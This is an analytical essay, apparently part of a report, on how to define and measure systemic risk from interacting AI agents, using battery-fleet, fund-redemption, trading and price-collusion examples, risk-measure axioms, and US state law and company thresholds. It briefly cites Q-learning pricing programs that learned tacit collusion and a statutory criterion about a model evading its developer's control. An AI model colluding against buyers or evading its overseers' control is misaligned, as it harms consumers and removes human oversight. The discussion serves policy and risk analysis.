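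The alone test applies cleanly here because the model stayed the same at every group size, so the change must have come from the agents' encounters. But the choice of model still affected which word a group settled on. Given "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups running on Qwen and on Microsoft's Phi settled on "her", and groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Flint and colleagues tested only groups in which every agent had the same model, and they rewarded agreement, so the results don't show how a mixed group without that incentive would behave.

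For influence through a shared resource, the best experiment so far concerns a mutual fund. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper of the European Central Bank, replaced the investors in a standard model of fund redemptions with AI agents. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them must decide whether to redeem it now for a payment of 1 or to stay. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If $W$ investors redeem, staying pays

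$$\frac{50-1.25\,W}{50-W}\cdot 2\theta,$$

where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At $\theta=0.6$, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and 0.79 if all 29 others do. It takes 21 other investors to make leaving the better choice, much as it takes six fleets to exceed the reserve.

Anand and colleagues first tested a single AI investor alone. It redeemed when $\theta$ was below about 0.5 and stayed when it was higher, which is the efficient choice. They then put 30 investors into the fund together. When the investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays, all 30 redeemed up to a $\theta$ of about 0.56. Between about 0.5 and 0.56, they all left a fund that any one of them would have stayed in alone. They exchanged no messages and affected each other only by taking money out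 of the fund.

The other type of investor was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, called separately for each of the 30. All received identical prompts, and the researchers set the randomness of the answers to zero. When $\theta$ was between 0.5 and 0.77, the range in which the best choice depends on what others do, some redeemed and some stayed. Their written reasoning showed different expectations of one another. When each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of $\theta$ instead of the exact value, their reasoning converged, and all expected the others to redeem below some cutoff.

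Another version of the experiment is harder to classify. Anand and colleagues added a risk of default, so that investors who stayed received nothing with probability $1-\theta$, and raised the payoff for staying in a fund that survived, so that average payoffs were unchanged. But the Q-learning investors now redeemed even when $\theta$ was above 0.77, where staying pays more on average whatever the others do. Each default lowered an investor's estimate of what staying pays. Once that estimate fell below the certain payment of 1 for redeeming, the investor hardly ever tried staying again and so never corrected the error.

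That mechanism doesn't require a second investor, and 30 copies of one learning method may simply share a weakness. The single-investor run had no default risk, so it can't show whether the mechanism would operate with one investor. But the other investors probably contribute. At $\theta=0.8$, staying is worth 1.6 on average if nobody redeems and about 1.05 if all the others do, so once the others have left, a small error in estimating that value is enough to make an investor leave too.

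### Is a shared model an interaction or a common shock?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists among systemic risks the possibility that agents trained on similar data will converge on similar strategies without collaborating. It treats this risk as new on the ground that correlated human behaviour is always intentional, but pedestrians on the Millennium Bridge fell into step without meaning to. Convergence among agents still raises the question of whether they have interacted if they act alike only because they share a model.

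*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives the example of a fleet of medical triage assistants that run on one clinical model. If the model misreads a symptom, every assistant misjudges the patients who have it. This can reasonably be called a common shock, because no assistant learns of another's mistake or makes it worse, and each would have made the same mistake alone.

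One can also doubt that the assistants are many agents at all. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a study of AI-run wealth management, uses a formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers among $N$ agents:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' decisions. Ten battery fleets that decide independently count as ten. If they all follow one price, $\bar\rho$ is 1 and they count as one. At the current concentration of chatbot use, with one provider holding about 80 percent, Kohli calculates that the market views of millions of AI advisers would amount to those of two independent investors. A single controller in charge of all ten fleets could cause the same outage, so Hammond and colleagues' condition might exclude it.

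The opposite case starts from where the harm arises. A low price makes every fleet charge, but charging harms nobody until six fleets draw on the same reserve. If each fleet had its own separate grid with a reserve of 200 MW, the same price would make all ten charge at the same moment and every light would stay on. The triage assistants would do just as much damage in ten separate hospitals. One can express the difference as

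$$I=H(\text{all})-\sum_i H(i),$$

where $H(\text{all})$ is the harm that the agents do together and $H(i)$ is the harm that agent $i$ does alone. If ten assistants would injure three patients each, and together they injure 30, then $I$ is zero. In the outage, every $H(i)$ is zero and $I$ is the whole district. The sum makes sense only for harms that add up, such as injured patients. It doesn't work for a fall in a share price, which all investors experience at once.

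The two descriptions of the battery outage are compatible, because the shared price explains why the fleets acted alike and the shared reserve explains why acting alike did harm. In Halpern's causal models, the price is one variable that influences ten others, and those ten determine whether the district has power. The outage would not have happened that afternoon without the low price, so the price was a necessary cause, though no single fleet was. A shared model is likewise a common cause of behaviour, and the harm comes from interaction only if the agents' actions also combine. By that test, the harm from the triage failure doesn't come from interaction, however many patients it injures. A definition meant to cover it has to include common shocks explicitly, as de Bandt and Hartmann's broad sense does.

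Halpern's tests also suggest how to count copies. They change one variable and leave the rules for the others alone, so copies are separate agents if someone can switch off or alter one without altering the rest. Anand and colleagues' 30 language-model investors are clearly separate by this test, since the same model with the same prompt reached different decisions. A central program that sends charging orders to ten batteries counts as one agent controlling all ten.

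### What shared models add to joint selling

Records of agents' behaviour often can't show whether the agents moved together because they influenced one another or because they responded to the same signal. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which several firms train trading agents on overlapping data towards a similar goal. The correlation between the agents' positions was about the same in calm and stressed markets, but the risk that the firms would suffer heavy losses together rose from 39.2 percent in calm conditions to 79.3 percent under stress, because a common stress signal overwhelmed the small differences between the agents. The paper also notes that agents can become correlated by learning about one another, as when trading programs learn to ride a bubble. To distinguish the two causes, an experimenter would have to change one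 agent's behaviour and see whether the others respond.

Kohli went further and varied what the agents share in a simulated market, where AI agents manage 5 percent of all shares for clients. Each agent forms views on 20 shares, using a model from one of several providers. Half of the agents follow an automatic rule that reduces their holdings when prices become turbulent, and three in ten follow one that halves their holdings after a client has lost 15 percent. Prices follow real American share returns from 1990 to 2022, plus the effect of the agents' own trades. Kohli measured joint selling by how far those trades push the whole market down over five days in the worst one percent of cases. When one provider served 80 percent of the agents, the figure was 1.41 percent.

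Replacing that market with ten providers of equal size changed the figure by 0.2 percent, with an uncertainty of 5 percent either way, so the shared models added nothing measurable to market-wide selling. An agent that favors one share usually sells another to buy it, so agents with the same opinion crowd into the same few shares without leaving the market. To push down the whole market, they have to reduce all their holdings at once, which they do when the risk rules require it. Giving the rules different thresholds and different memories of past turbulence cut joint selling by 52 percent. Adding slower trading and a cap on daily volume brought the reduction to 63 percent.

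This qualifies the worry in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that more capable models will act more alike, because similar opinions need not lead to joint selling. But other shared software can still cause it. Kohli's agents sell together because they have similar risk rules and measure turbulence in the same way.

Kohli also estimated how strongly the agents reacted to one another's sales. Suppose that an outside event lowers prices by 1 percent, and that the agents' response to any fall lowers them by a further fraction $\kappa$ of that fall. The total fall is then

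$$1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\ \text{percent},$$

and $\kappa$ is also the share of the total that comes from agents reacting to the effects of their own and one another's selling. At $\kappa=0.5$ the fall doubles. In the simulated markets $\kappa$ was small, and leaving it out made Kohli's forecasts of joint selling no worse. Most of the selling was a similar response to the same outside turbulence. As with the batteries, the agents acted alike because of a common signal, and their actions combined in one market.

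The models mattered much more when one of them was wrong. Kohli fed a false pessimistic signal to the agents of a single provider for five days. The market fell by up to 105 basis points when that provider served 80 percent of the agents, 67 when it served 40 percent, and 19 when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same false signal reached every provider, the fall was about the same regardless of the number of providers.

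These results come from one simulation by one researcher. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the simulation represents other investors only with a formula for how prices respond to trades. Real traders might see the agents' sales coming and buy, which would soften the fall, or sell first, which would deepen it. Kohli acknowledges both possibilities and notes that large-scale data on trading by such agents do not yet exist.

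### An attacker, a cartel and a person in the loop

Suppose an attacker sends the ten battery fleets a false low price and they all charge, cutting off the district's power. The harm comes from interaction even though there is one culprit. The district would keep its power without the attacker, but the attacker can't cause the outage with a false price that no fleet reads. The smallest failing set therefore consists of the attacker and six fleets. Chockler and Halpern's measure reflects both the interaction and the single culprit, giving the attacker a degree of responsibility of 1 and each fleet 1/5. If the attacker instead blows up the district's power line, the harm doesn't come from interaction, because the smallest failing set contains only the attacker.

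The number of attackers needed to make a group fail can depend on their goal. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) returned to the naming game and added a minority of agents that always choose the same word. The minority needed to overturn a convention varied greatly with the existing convention and the one the minority promoted, although researchers have often treated it as a property of the population. Some conventions gave way without any attackers, and others survived every direct attempt to overturn them. In a small proportion of cases, first moving the population to an intermediate convention reduced the number of attackers required. A group that resists one form of pressure may therefore give way to another, so a figure for its smallest failing set means little unless the harm is specified.

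Deliberate collusion is easier to classify, but it shows how the tests can be misapplied. Suppose two sellers agree to charge 12 euros for something they would otherwise sell for 10. If the alone test removes one seller from the market, the other becomes a monopolist and can charge 12 without any agreement. The test should instead keep both sellers and change only one seller's behaviour. If one goes back to charging 10 euros, the other loses its customers and can't keep charging 12. Each seller's participation is necessary for the harm but not sufficient, so the harm comes from interaction.

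The sellers' intentions don't change this result, though they matter for punishment. Anand and colleagues cite experiments by Calvano and others in which Q-learning programs learned tacit collusion, and the tests give the same result for those programs as for a deliberate cartel. A definition that leaves out deliberate harm needs a separate condition, because requiring interaction won't exclude it. The result does change if the sellers let one program set both prices, since a single agent is then enough to cause the harm.

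People complicate the count of agents more than attackers or cartels do. Darius and colleagues include them among the agents, with good reason. In Kohli's model, a client has a 10 percent chance of consulting the AI adviser on a day after the market has stood still, and a 40 percent chance after a move twice the usual size. Each consultation can lead to new trades, so the clients' attention helps to synchronise agents that would otherwise trade at different times. None of the six remedies Kohli tested acts on attention alone, so its share of the effect is unknown.

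But if every person counts, almost every harm involving AI has at least two agents, a system and its user. A narrower rule counts a person as a participant only if what they did depended on what the other agents did. Suppose an official approves every decision that a welfare program proposes, without reading any of them. The official may be negligent, but an automatic "yes" would have had the same effect, so the harm comes from the program alone. Suppose instead that the official used to check every file but checks fewer each month because the program is usually right. When the program begins to make errors, the official misses them. The old level of checking would have caught them, and a program that had made errors from the start would have kept the official alert. This harm required both of them, and it came from how the official responded to the program.

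## Do only negative events count?

The same ten decisions that cut off a district also gave the battery owners cheap electricity. Every definition of multi-agent risk compared so far, including that of Darius and colleagues, covers only the harm. But the international standard for risk management uses "risk" for good results as well as bad ones.

### Two meanings of "risk"

The International Organization for Standardization's standard 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, 2018). According to its notes, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk*, an effect is a deviation from the expected and can be positive, negative or both. Under this definition, a battery owner who expects to earn €100,000 in an afternoon, but may earn anything from nothing to €300,000, faces a single risk that includes earning more than expected as well as less.

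The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted this idea for AI in *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter defines risk as a combination of probability and consequence, where the consequences can be positive, negative or both. Both documents are under revision. ISO closed the comment period on a draft of its next edition on 1 March 2026. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and none of those changes concerns the definition of risk.

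Safety regulators mostly use the word "risk" for harm. In its 2021 risk lexicon, Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) calls an event that can have a negative impact a risk and one that can have a positive impact an opportunity. A collection of definitions by the German research organisation Fraunhofer includes two more that cover only harm. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a weakness and cause harm. Climate-ADAPT, a European platform on adapting to climate change, defines it as the probability of an event combined with its negative consequences.

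*Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) lists seven acceptable definitions of risk. Some mention only unwanted consequences, while others are neutral, such as "the deviation from a reference value and associated uncertainties". The two kinds are closer than they look, because the glossary adds that at least one possible outcome is always undesirable. A free lottery ticket would therefore carry no risk under any of the seven. The definitions differ in what else they include once some harm is possible.

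The best case for including gains is that the people ISO had in mind create and protect value in organisations and have to make decisions. Suppose a grid operator can choose between two charging schedules, each with a one percent daily chance of an outage. One saves customers €50,000 a day and the other saves them €5,000. An assessment that lists only harms would rate the two schedules the same. Another reason is that gains and harms in multi-agent systems often come from the same mechanism. Five fleets that charge together store cheap power without harming anyone, but adding a sixth causes an outage. An analyst who studied only the outages would learn little about how the system behaves just before one.

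The best argument for limiting risk to harm is that the people harmed may get none of the gain. An organisation can reasonably weigh its own profits against its own losses, but a regulator or a resident of the district that lost power is in a different position. NIST acknowledges that the communities an AI system harms are not always its users. Its framework also has a second formula for negative impact alone, and it says development and deployment should cease when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels". If the important warnings all need the word "negative", it is simpler to define risk as negative from the start.

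OPSS's version sorts events into risks and opportunities, but an event such as the battery outage is both. Classifying it as a risk because someone was harmed would work, but if the larger gains made it an opportunity, the classification would hide the district's loss. The definition therefore must specify whose results count and how to combine them.

### Negative for whom?

If each of the ten owners in the battery example gains €0.2 million from the cheap electricity and the district without power loses €1.5 million, whether the event is negative depends on whether the district is counted. The same is true under Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict.

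ISO's definition doesn't specify whose view to take. According to its notes, objectives can have different aspects and apply at different levels, so the owners' company, the grid operator and the region could each apply the standard correctly and disagree about whether the event is positive or negative. This is harmless for an organisation, which knows its own objectives, but a multi-agent system has no single owner whose objectives could settle the disagreement.

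Price collusion is a harder case because nearly all of the buyers' loss is the sellers' gain. Suppose the two sellers' programs have learned to charge €12 for a product they could sell for the €10 it costs to make. Buyers would take 100,000 units at €10 but take only 90,000 at €12. The sellers gain €180,000, all of it from the buyers. The buyers also go without 10,000 units that were worth, say, €11 each to them on average. At €10 they would have come out €1 ahead on each, so they lose another €10,000. Buyers are €190,000 worse off, but the combined loss to buyers and sellers is only €10,000. If the buyers had been unable to do without the product, as with electricity, they would have taken all 100,000 units and the combined loss would have been zero.

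Suppose the collusion breaks down and the price returns to €10, so the sellers lose €180,000. If every loss counts, the end of the cartel is almost as bad as its beginning, which can't be right.

The mistake was to measure gains and losses from the competitive price in the first calculation and from the price during the collusion in the second. If the competitive price is the reference throughout, the buyers are €190,000 behind while the collusion lasts, and nobody is behind after it ends. This answer is sensible, but it depends on deciding that the market's purpose is to supply goods at a competitive price, which the term "negative event" doesn't specify.

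Reference points matter outside markets too. If each battery owner had expected to gain €0.3 million, the actual gain of €0.2 million would be a negative deviation under ISO's definition, and the outcome would be negative for all eleven parties. Restricting risk to harm doesn't avoid this, because OPSS allows "harm" to include preventing a benefit. A definition has to state the reference point as well as which sign of deviation counts. For the outage, the natural reference point is an ordinary day on which nobody charges and everyone has power, and the figures of +€0.2 million and −€1.5 million are measured from it.

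### From eleven results to one figure

The dispute over whether only negative events count can be expressed as a formula, using a rule for combining participants' results. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) imagine a regulator comparing whole economies. Each economy is a table of every participant's profit or loss in every possible scenario, and the regulator wants one number for each table, higher for riskier economies. They write about financial firms, but Moallemi says in Columbia Business School's *Unraveling Systemic Risk* that the method works for the collective behaviour of any set of agents.

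They require the number to obey five conditions, or axioms.

1. *Monotonicity.* If every participant loses at least as much in one economy as in another, in every scenario, the first economy is at least as risky.
2. *Positive homogeneity.* Doubling every gain and every loss doubles the risk.
3. *Preference consistency.* If the regulator prefers one economy's results to another's in each scenario separately, that economy can't be the riskier one overall.
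4. *Convexity.* Diversification doesn't add risk. A mixture of two economies is no riskier than the weighted average of the two, and neither is an economy whose risk in each scenario is the average of theirs.
5. *Normalisation.* If every participant is certain to lose one euro, the risk equals the number of participants. This only fixes the scale.

Chen and colleagues prove that any measure that obeys all five splits into two steps. An aggregation rule $\Lambda$ first turns the participants' results in one scenario into a single figure for the system. A base risk measure $\rho_0$, of the kind that banks already use for a single firm, then turns the figures for all the scenarios into one number:

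$$\text{systemic risk}=\rho_0\big(\Lambda(x^{1}),\,\Lambda(x^{2}),\,\dots,\,\Lambda(x^{S})\big),$$

where $x^{s}$ is the list of everyone's results in scenario $s$. The proof also runs the other way, so a regulator can choose the two steps independently. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016) describes the division of labour in similar terms: the aggregation rule determines how much each participant's result contributes in a given state of the world, and the base measure quantifies the risk of the total.

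The proof relies mainly on preference consistency, which can make a policy that always harms the same people count as no riskier than one that spreads the harm. Regulators may not like this. Suppose the grid operator has to cut off one of the five districts in every shortage. It could always choose the same district, or draw lots. If an outage harms every district equally and the rule treats the districts alike, each shortage is equally bad under both policies, so preference consistency forces their systemic risk to be equal. Residents of the district that always loses power would disagree, but the framework measures only how much the system loses in each scenario, not whether the same people bear the loss every time.

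The question about negative events falls entirely within the first step. With gains as positive numbers and losses as negative ones (Chen and colleagues use the opposite signs), two of the rules they discuss are

$$\Lambda_{\text{net}}(x)=\sum_i x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Lambda_{\text{loss}}(x)=\sum_i \min(x_i,0).$$

The net rule adds everything up. The loss rule replaces every gain by zero and adds up what remains. On the day of the outage they give

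$$\Lambda_{\text{net}}=10\times 0.2-1.5=+0.5,\qquad \Lambda_{\text{loss}}=10\times 0-1.5=-1.5$$

in millions of euros. By the net rule the region had a good day.

For the second step, suppose this happens on one day in a hundred and nobody gains or loses anything on the other 99. The base measure could be the average over all days, or the average over only the worst days, say the worst one percent. Finance calls the second average expected shortfall or conditional value at risk.

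| | Net rule | Loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| The day of the outage | Gain of €0.5 million | Loss of €1.5 million |
| Average over all days | Gain of €5,000 a day | Loss of €15,000 a day |
| Average over the worst 1% of days | Zero | Loss of €1.5 million |

The bottom row shows a zero because the net rule counts the outage as the best day of the hundred, so the worst one percent consists of ordinary days on which nothing happened. A base measure designed to find disasters therefore misses the outage. No other base measure can correct this, because the net rule removes the district's loss before the second step.

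Under the loss rule, the average over the worst one percent of days is a hundred times the average over all days, although both describe the same facts. The all-day average of €15,000 would suit an insurer that covers hundreds of such regions. It is much less useful to this region, which will never lose €15,000 in a day. Aven and colleagues say more generally that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk but not otherwise, and that no such figure is the risk itself. The average over the worst days also depends on how many days count as the worst. If the worst five percent count instead of one, the average includes four neutral days for each outage and falls from €1.5 million to €0.3 million.

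Both rules also ignore how a loss is spread. A €1.5 million loss to one district counts the same as a €100 loss to each of 15,000 households, although the difference matters for severity.

### When gains may cancel losses

Chen and colleagues give a practical reason for distrusting the net rule, which treats the system as if it had a single owner. An investor who owns shares in eleven firms can offset a loss at one with profits from the other ten, because the gains and losses all fall to the same person. A regulator usually can't take one firm's profit to cover a loss at another firm with a different owner.

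That also suggests when the net rule would be acceptable. Suppose the ten owners have agreed to pay for any outage they cause. Each pays the district €0.15 million of the €0.2 million it gained, which covers the district's €1.5 million loss and leaves each owner with €0.05 million. The net is still +€0.5 million, but no one is worse off, so the outage doesn't count as harmful under either rule. The two rules therefore disagree only when the winners could compensate the losers but don't.

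Some later mathematical work includes such payments in the measure. Ararat and Feinstein (2025), in *Can Nash inform capital requirements?*, distinguish three families of systemic risk measures by where the rescue money enters the calculation. In the oldest family, which Chen and colleagues started, the regulator first combines everyone's results and then works out how much money would make the total acceptable. In the second, each institution gets its own amount of capital in advance, and the regulator combines the results afterwards. In the third, a common fund pays whichever institution needs help once the scenario is known.

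In the outage example with the loss rule, the first family sets the requirement at €1.5 million, wherever the money is held. The second takes into account who holds it, because €1.5 million in the battery owners' accounts does nothing for the district. A common fund could send the money to the district that needs it, even if a different district lost power next time. But money can't repair every loss. If the outage stops a resident's ventilator, a payment to the district the next morning doesn't undo the harm to that resident.

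The loss rule has a weakness that the net rule lacks, because its result depends on who counts as one participant. Suppose the district's residents own all ten fleets through a cooperative. If we count them all as one participant, they gained €0.5 million and the loss rule gives zero. If we count the district and each fleet separately, the rule gives a loss of €1.5 million. Merging them is fair if the cooperative actually shares out the money, but it would be deceptive for a consultant to merge ten unrelated fleets and a district without power into "the regional energy community" to make the loss disappear.

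The result also depends on the length of the accounting period. If the district saves €20,000 a day from cheaper power, over a hundred days it saves €2 million and loses €1.5 million in the outage, for a net gain of €500,000. The loss rule counts the outage when applied to daily results but not when applied to the hundred-day total. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to fix the participants and the period before looking at the results.

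### Putting the interaction inside the rule

Both rules start from final results. If lightning had cost the district €1.5 million on a day when each owner happened to earn €0.2 million, each rule would give the same figure as it does for the outage. A definition that requires harm to come from interaction needs a rule that starts with what each participant did or suffered before the others were affected, and then works out the consequences.

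Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, supplied the standard way to do this for debts. Firms owe money to one another, so what one can pay depends on what the others pay it. The model therefore determines all payments at once. If firm $i$ owes $\bar p_i$ in total and has outside assets worth $e_i$, it pays

$$p_i=\min\Big(\bar p_i,\; e_i+\sum_j \Pi_{ji}\,p_j\Big),$$

where $\Pi_{ji}$ is the share of firm $j$'s debts that it owes to firm $i$. In words, a firm pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise hands over everything it has. A firm can't pay out more than that, because its owners have limited liability. To find the payments, one can start by assuming that everyone pays in full, see who can't, lower their payments, see who can't pay now, and continue until nothing changes. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that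 under mild conditions there is only one.

A chain of three firms shows the effect. Firm A owes €10 million to B, B owes €10 million to C, and C owes €10 million to its depositors. A has €10 million of its own, while B and C have €2 million each. A can pay B, which lets B pay C and C pay its depositors. Then A loses €8 million on an investment. It pays its last €2 million to B, which adds its own €2 million and pays C €4 million. C adds its own €2 million and pays the depositors €6 million, which leaves them €4 million short.

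The owners of B have lost €2 million, the owners of C €2 million and the depositors €4 million, which adds up to the €8 million A lost on its investment. In this model the chain of defaults changes who bears the loss but doesn't increase it, so a rule that adds up everyone's final losses can't detect the contagion. Real bankruptcies add to the loss because legal fees and hurried sales use up part of what is left. To detect the contagion in the model, a rule has to single out a particular quantity, such as the depositors' loss or the unpaid debts. The depositors lose €4 million, but would have lost €8 million had A owed them the money directly. The unpaid debts are €8 million at A, €6 million at B and €4 million at C, or €18 million in all.

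Ararat and Feinstein interpret the combined figure as the impact of a shock on society, which fits the first of these choices. Firms then matter only through their effect on what depositors receive. Chen and colleagues chose something closer to the second. Their contagion rule adds up the unpaid debts, but it also lets the regulator put money into a firm at a cost of $\gamma$ per euro, where $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and it uses the lowest possible total of unpaid debt and rescue costs. With $\gamma=1.5$ in the example, the total is lowest when the regulator gives A €6 million. The first €4 million reduces unpaid debt all along the chain, and the next €2 million reduces it at A and B. Each further euro would cost €1.50 but reduce unpaid debt by only €1, at A. The regulator therefore leaves A €2 million short, which B can absorb. The system's figure is €2 million of unpaid debt plus €9 million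 for the rescue, or €11 million, compared with €18 million if the regulator did nothing.

In both versions, the weight of a loss depends on everyone else's position. If A had lost only €4 million, the depositors would have received everything they were owed. Each euro A loses beyond that costs them a full euro, because B and C have nothing left to absorb it. A simple sum can't capture this because it gives every euro A loses the same weight.

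Risk measures that give each participant its own figure, rather than combining results, can miss the connections between participants. Ararat and Feinstein cite their earlier proof that, for a broad class of convex measures of this kind, each bank's capital requirement can depend only on its own finances.

The battery fleets owe one another nothing, but they share a reserve of 200 MW. If fleet $i$ adds $q_i$ megawatts of demand, the shortage is

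$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i q_i-200\Big).$$

This rule starts from the agents' actions and includes their interaction. It gives zero for five fleets and 200 MW for ten. But it breaks one of the five axioms, which requires the risk to double when demand doubles. Doubling the demand of five fleets should therefore leave the risk at zero, but it causes a blackout. Any system with a fixed reserve has this problem. The fixed debts in Eisenberg and Noe's model violate the same axiom, so Chen and colleagues leave limited liability out of their own contagion rule. They also note that the division into two steps still holds without this axiom if the other axioms are met.

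Convexity also fails if the operator can switch off only whole districts. Suppose four fleets cause no harm and eight cause the loss of one district. Convexity would allow six fleets, the average of the two, to cause the loss of at most half a district, but they also cause the loss of a whole one. *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* develops a framework that doesn't require convexity. So Moallemi's claim that the method suits any set of agents is right about the two steps, but not about all the axioms that originally came with them. Proportional risk and the benefits of diversification are reasonable assumptions for an investor's portfolio but poor ones for a system that works well up to a limit and then fails.

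### Do uncounted gains condemn useful systems?

The loss rule stops the battery owners' profits from cancelling out the district's loss, but it also seems to justify banning systems that do more good than harm. Suppose the fleets save the region's customers €50,000 on an average day by storing cheap power. Under the loss rule, the fleets carry an expected loss of €15,000 a day, and a region without them carries none. A regulator who minimised only this figure would ban the batteries and leave the region €35,000 a day worse off. The same reasoning would ban most useful technologies, since almost all of them sometimes harm somebody.

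The usual reply is that benefits belong in the decision about whether to accept a risk, not in the definition of risk. OPSS defines risk only in terms of harm and considers benefits under "risk tolerability", the question of whether society accepts a risk in view of what it gets in return. Similarly, a doctor may tell a patient that an operation has a two percent risk of paralysis and give the chance of a cure separately, so that the patient can weigh the two.

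The reply is a good one, mainly because separate accounts keep information that a net figure loses. Anyone can calculate a net figure of €35,000 from a benefit of €50,000 and an expected loss of €15,000, but they can't recover those two numbers from the net figure, which could also describe a system that harms no one. Separate accounts also let people disagree about how to weigh harms against benefits. If the outage is listed separately, a resident who thinks an hour without power is worse than its price in euros can say so.

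The objection also rests partly on a mistaken comparison. Suppose that without batteries, demand on cold evenings would black out a district on two days in a hundred. The batteries prevent those outages by releasing power at the peak, but cause an outage on one day in a hundred by charging together. A list of harmful events caused by the agents would include only the outage from charging, which makes the batteries look like a new danger. But Chen and colleagues' measure compares whole economies. At €1.5 million per outage, the region loses an average of €30,000 a day without batteries and €15,000 with them. The batteries come out better under the loss rule even though it ignores everyone's gains, because the outages they prevent no longer add to the region's losses. Much of the benefit of safety systems, and of agents that balance a grid or detect fraud, comes from preventing harm in this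 way.

The reply holds only if someone considers both the losses and the savings before deciding, and some rules leave out that step. If a contract obliges the grid operator to disconnect any group of agents whose expected loss exceeds €10,000 a day, the operator must disconnect the batteries however much they save, because the definition of risk settles the decision. It would be sensible to change the contract so that the operator has to consider the savings before disconnecting any group. Redefining risk as a net figure would keep these batteries connected, but it would also keep connected a group of agents that earned its owners €2 million by blacking out a district every day.

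## How large or severe must an event be?

The battery outage cost the region €1.5 million if we count all losses and no gains. Whether that is enough to make it systemic depends on the size threshold and on what "large" means. The word can mean at least four things, which definitions of systemic risk rarely separate.

### Four measures of size

The *share impaired* is the fraction of the system that stops working. *Absolute harm* is the number of people hurt or the money lost, regardless of the system's size. *Duration* is how long the impairment lasts. *Reversibility* is whether the system and the people in it can return to their earlier state. Four invented events in the battery region show how far these measures can diverge.

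| Event | Share of demand cut | Absolute harm | Duration | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One district loses power | 20% | €1.5 million | One hour | Yes |
| The whole region loses power | 100% | €0.1 million | One minute | Yes |
| A fire destroys the only line to a village | 2% | €10 million | Six months | Yes, by rebuilding |
| A flicker stops one resident's ventilator | Almost none | One death | A few seconds | No |

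The regional blackout is the largest event by share, the village fire is the largest by cost and duration, and only the ventilator failure is irreversible. Even the share depends on whether we count supply or residents. If the region is 200 MW short, a fifth of its supply, the operator could cut off one district, which affects a fifth of the residents, or give every district a fifth less power, which affects all of them.

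Kaufman and Scott's phrase "breakdowns in an entire system" specifies only the share of the system affected. Read literally, it covers the one-minute blackout but not the other three events. De Bandt and Hartmann classify an event as strong based on whether other institutions fail, which is closer to reversibility, since a bankrupt bank seldom reopens. Darius and colleagues combine share and absolute harm in their later definition, which refers to a "large part" of the system and to "serious damage". None of these definitions mentions duration.

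### Two senses of "fatal"

The scope statement by Darius and colleagues refers to "detrimental or fatal events". "Fatal" can mean that people die, or that a system cannot recover, as when a fatal error ends a computer program.

Severe harm to a person and the failure of a system can each occur without the other. A triage assistant that misreads a symptom may kill a patient while the hospital carries on as before. Darius and colleagues describe agents that come to distrust a system and destroy it by leaving. For example, an online market ends if every seller abandons it, even though nobody has died.

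On either reading, "fatal" adds nothing to the scope statement, because every fatal event is also detrimental and "detrimental" has no minimum severity. The only condition on size is that the event must affect the entire system or its larger subsystems.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the usual definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A decline can qualify even if people survive, as long as they can't restore their civilisation. A pandemic that kills millions doesn't qualify if the survivors rebuild within a few years.

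### The numbers in law and company policy

Two American state laws define severity by absolute amounts of harm. *California SB 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most powerful AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a model foreseeably and materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident". New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same figures and condition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

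Other parts of the New York act exclude much of systemic risk. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, so a crash like that of October 1987 could wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars without adding to the total. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. Battery fleets that buy cheap electricity do none of these things, so the outage would probably fall outside the definition even if advanced models ran the fleets and a hundred people died.

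The single-incident condition is hard to apply because the act doesn't define "incident". Suppose a faulty update causes triage assistants in 51 hospitals to misjudge one patient each, and all 51 patients die. If the update counts as the incident, a single incident killed more than 50 people, but if each misjudgement counts separately, there were 51 incidents with one death each.

An earlier draft of the California bill would have made this case easier. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries but let them arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text halves the casualty threshold and drops the wider wording, so it covers smaller disasters but is less suited to those that develop slowly.

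OpenAI's threshold is much higher. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 500 people could be catastrophic under state law without meeting this definition. The company says its safeguards also address many lesser harms. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules and includes risks of "severe harm" in its definition of systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach.

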